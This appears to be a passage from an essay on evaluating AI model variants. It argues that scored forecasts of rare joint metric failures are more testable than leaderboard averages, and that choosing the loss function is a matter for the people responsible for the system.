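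A forecast becomes more valuable when the important combinations are rare. Suppose a new variant fails each of two metrics in 2% of runs, and the developer sees no double failures in 200 runs. That count alone is compatible with any double-failure rate up to about 1.5%. A forecaster who assumes independence predicts 0.04%, while one who has learned from earlier variants that half of all failures coincide predicts 1%. If a double failure is 100 times as bad as a single one, the difference between these predictions dominates the expected loss. The 200 runs provide little evidence about which forecaster is right, but the forecasters' scores on earlier variants can provide more. Using those scores assumes that the new variant behaves like the old ones, which the developer can use past results to test.

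Forecasts are also useful when the metrics come from separate benchmarks, or when the mix of tasks in real use differs from the test, because the developer then has no runs from which to count the combinations she cares about. But if she can never observe those combinations, she can't score the forecasts either, and she has no more evidence for an elaborate model than for a guess.

The main advantage of a scored forecast is that it can be wrong. If someone predicts double failures in 1% of runs and they occur in 5%, the error will show up in the score given enough data. A leaderboard average of 0.80 is not a prediction of anything in particular, so no later result can contradict it. A developer can still use the leaderboard's order as a forecast of something she cares about, such as incidents after release, and test that forecast.

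A scoring rule cannot determine the loss function, because every proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, whatever the developer values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that any combined score "encodes a substantive choice" about how to value the outcomes. That choice belongs to the people responsible for the system. If they disagree, the developer can report the break-even point instead of a single ranking. Variant 1 is better for anyone who thinks a double failure is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a single one, and variant 2 is better for everyone else.
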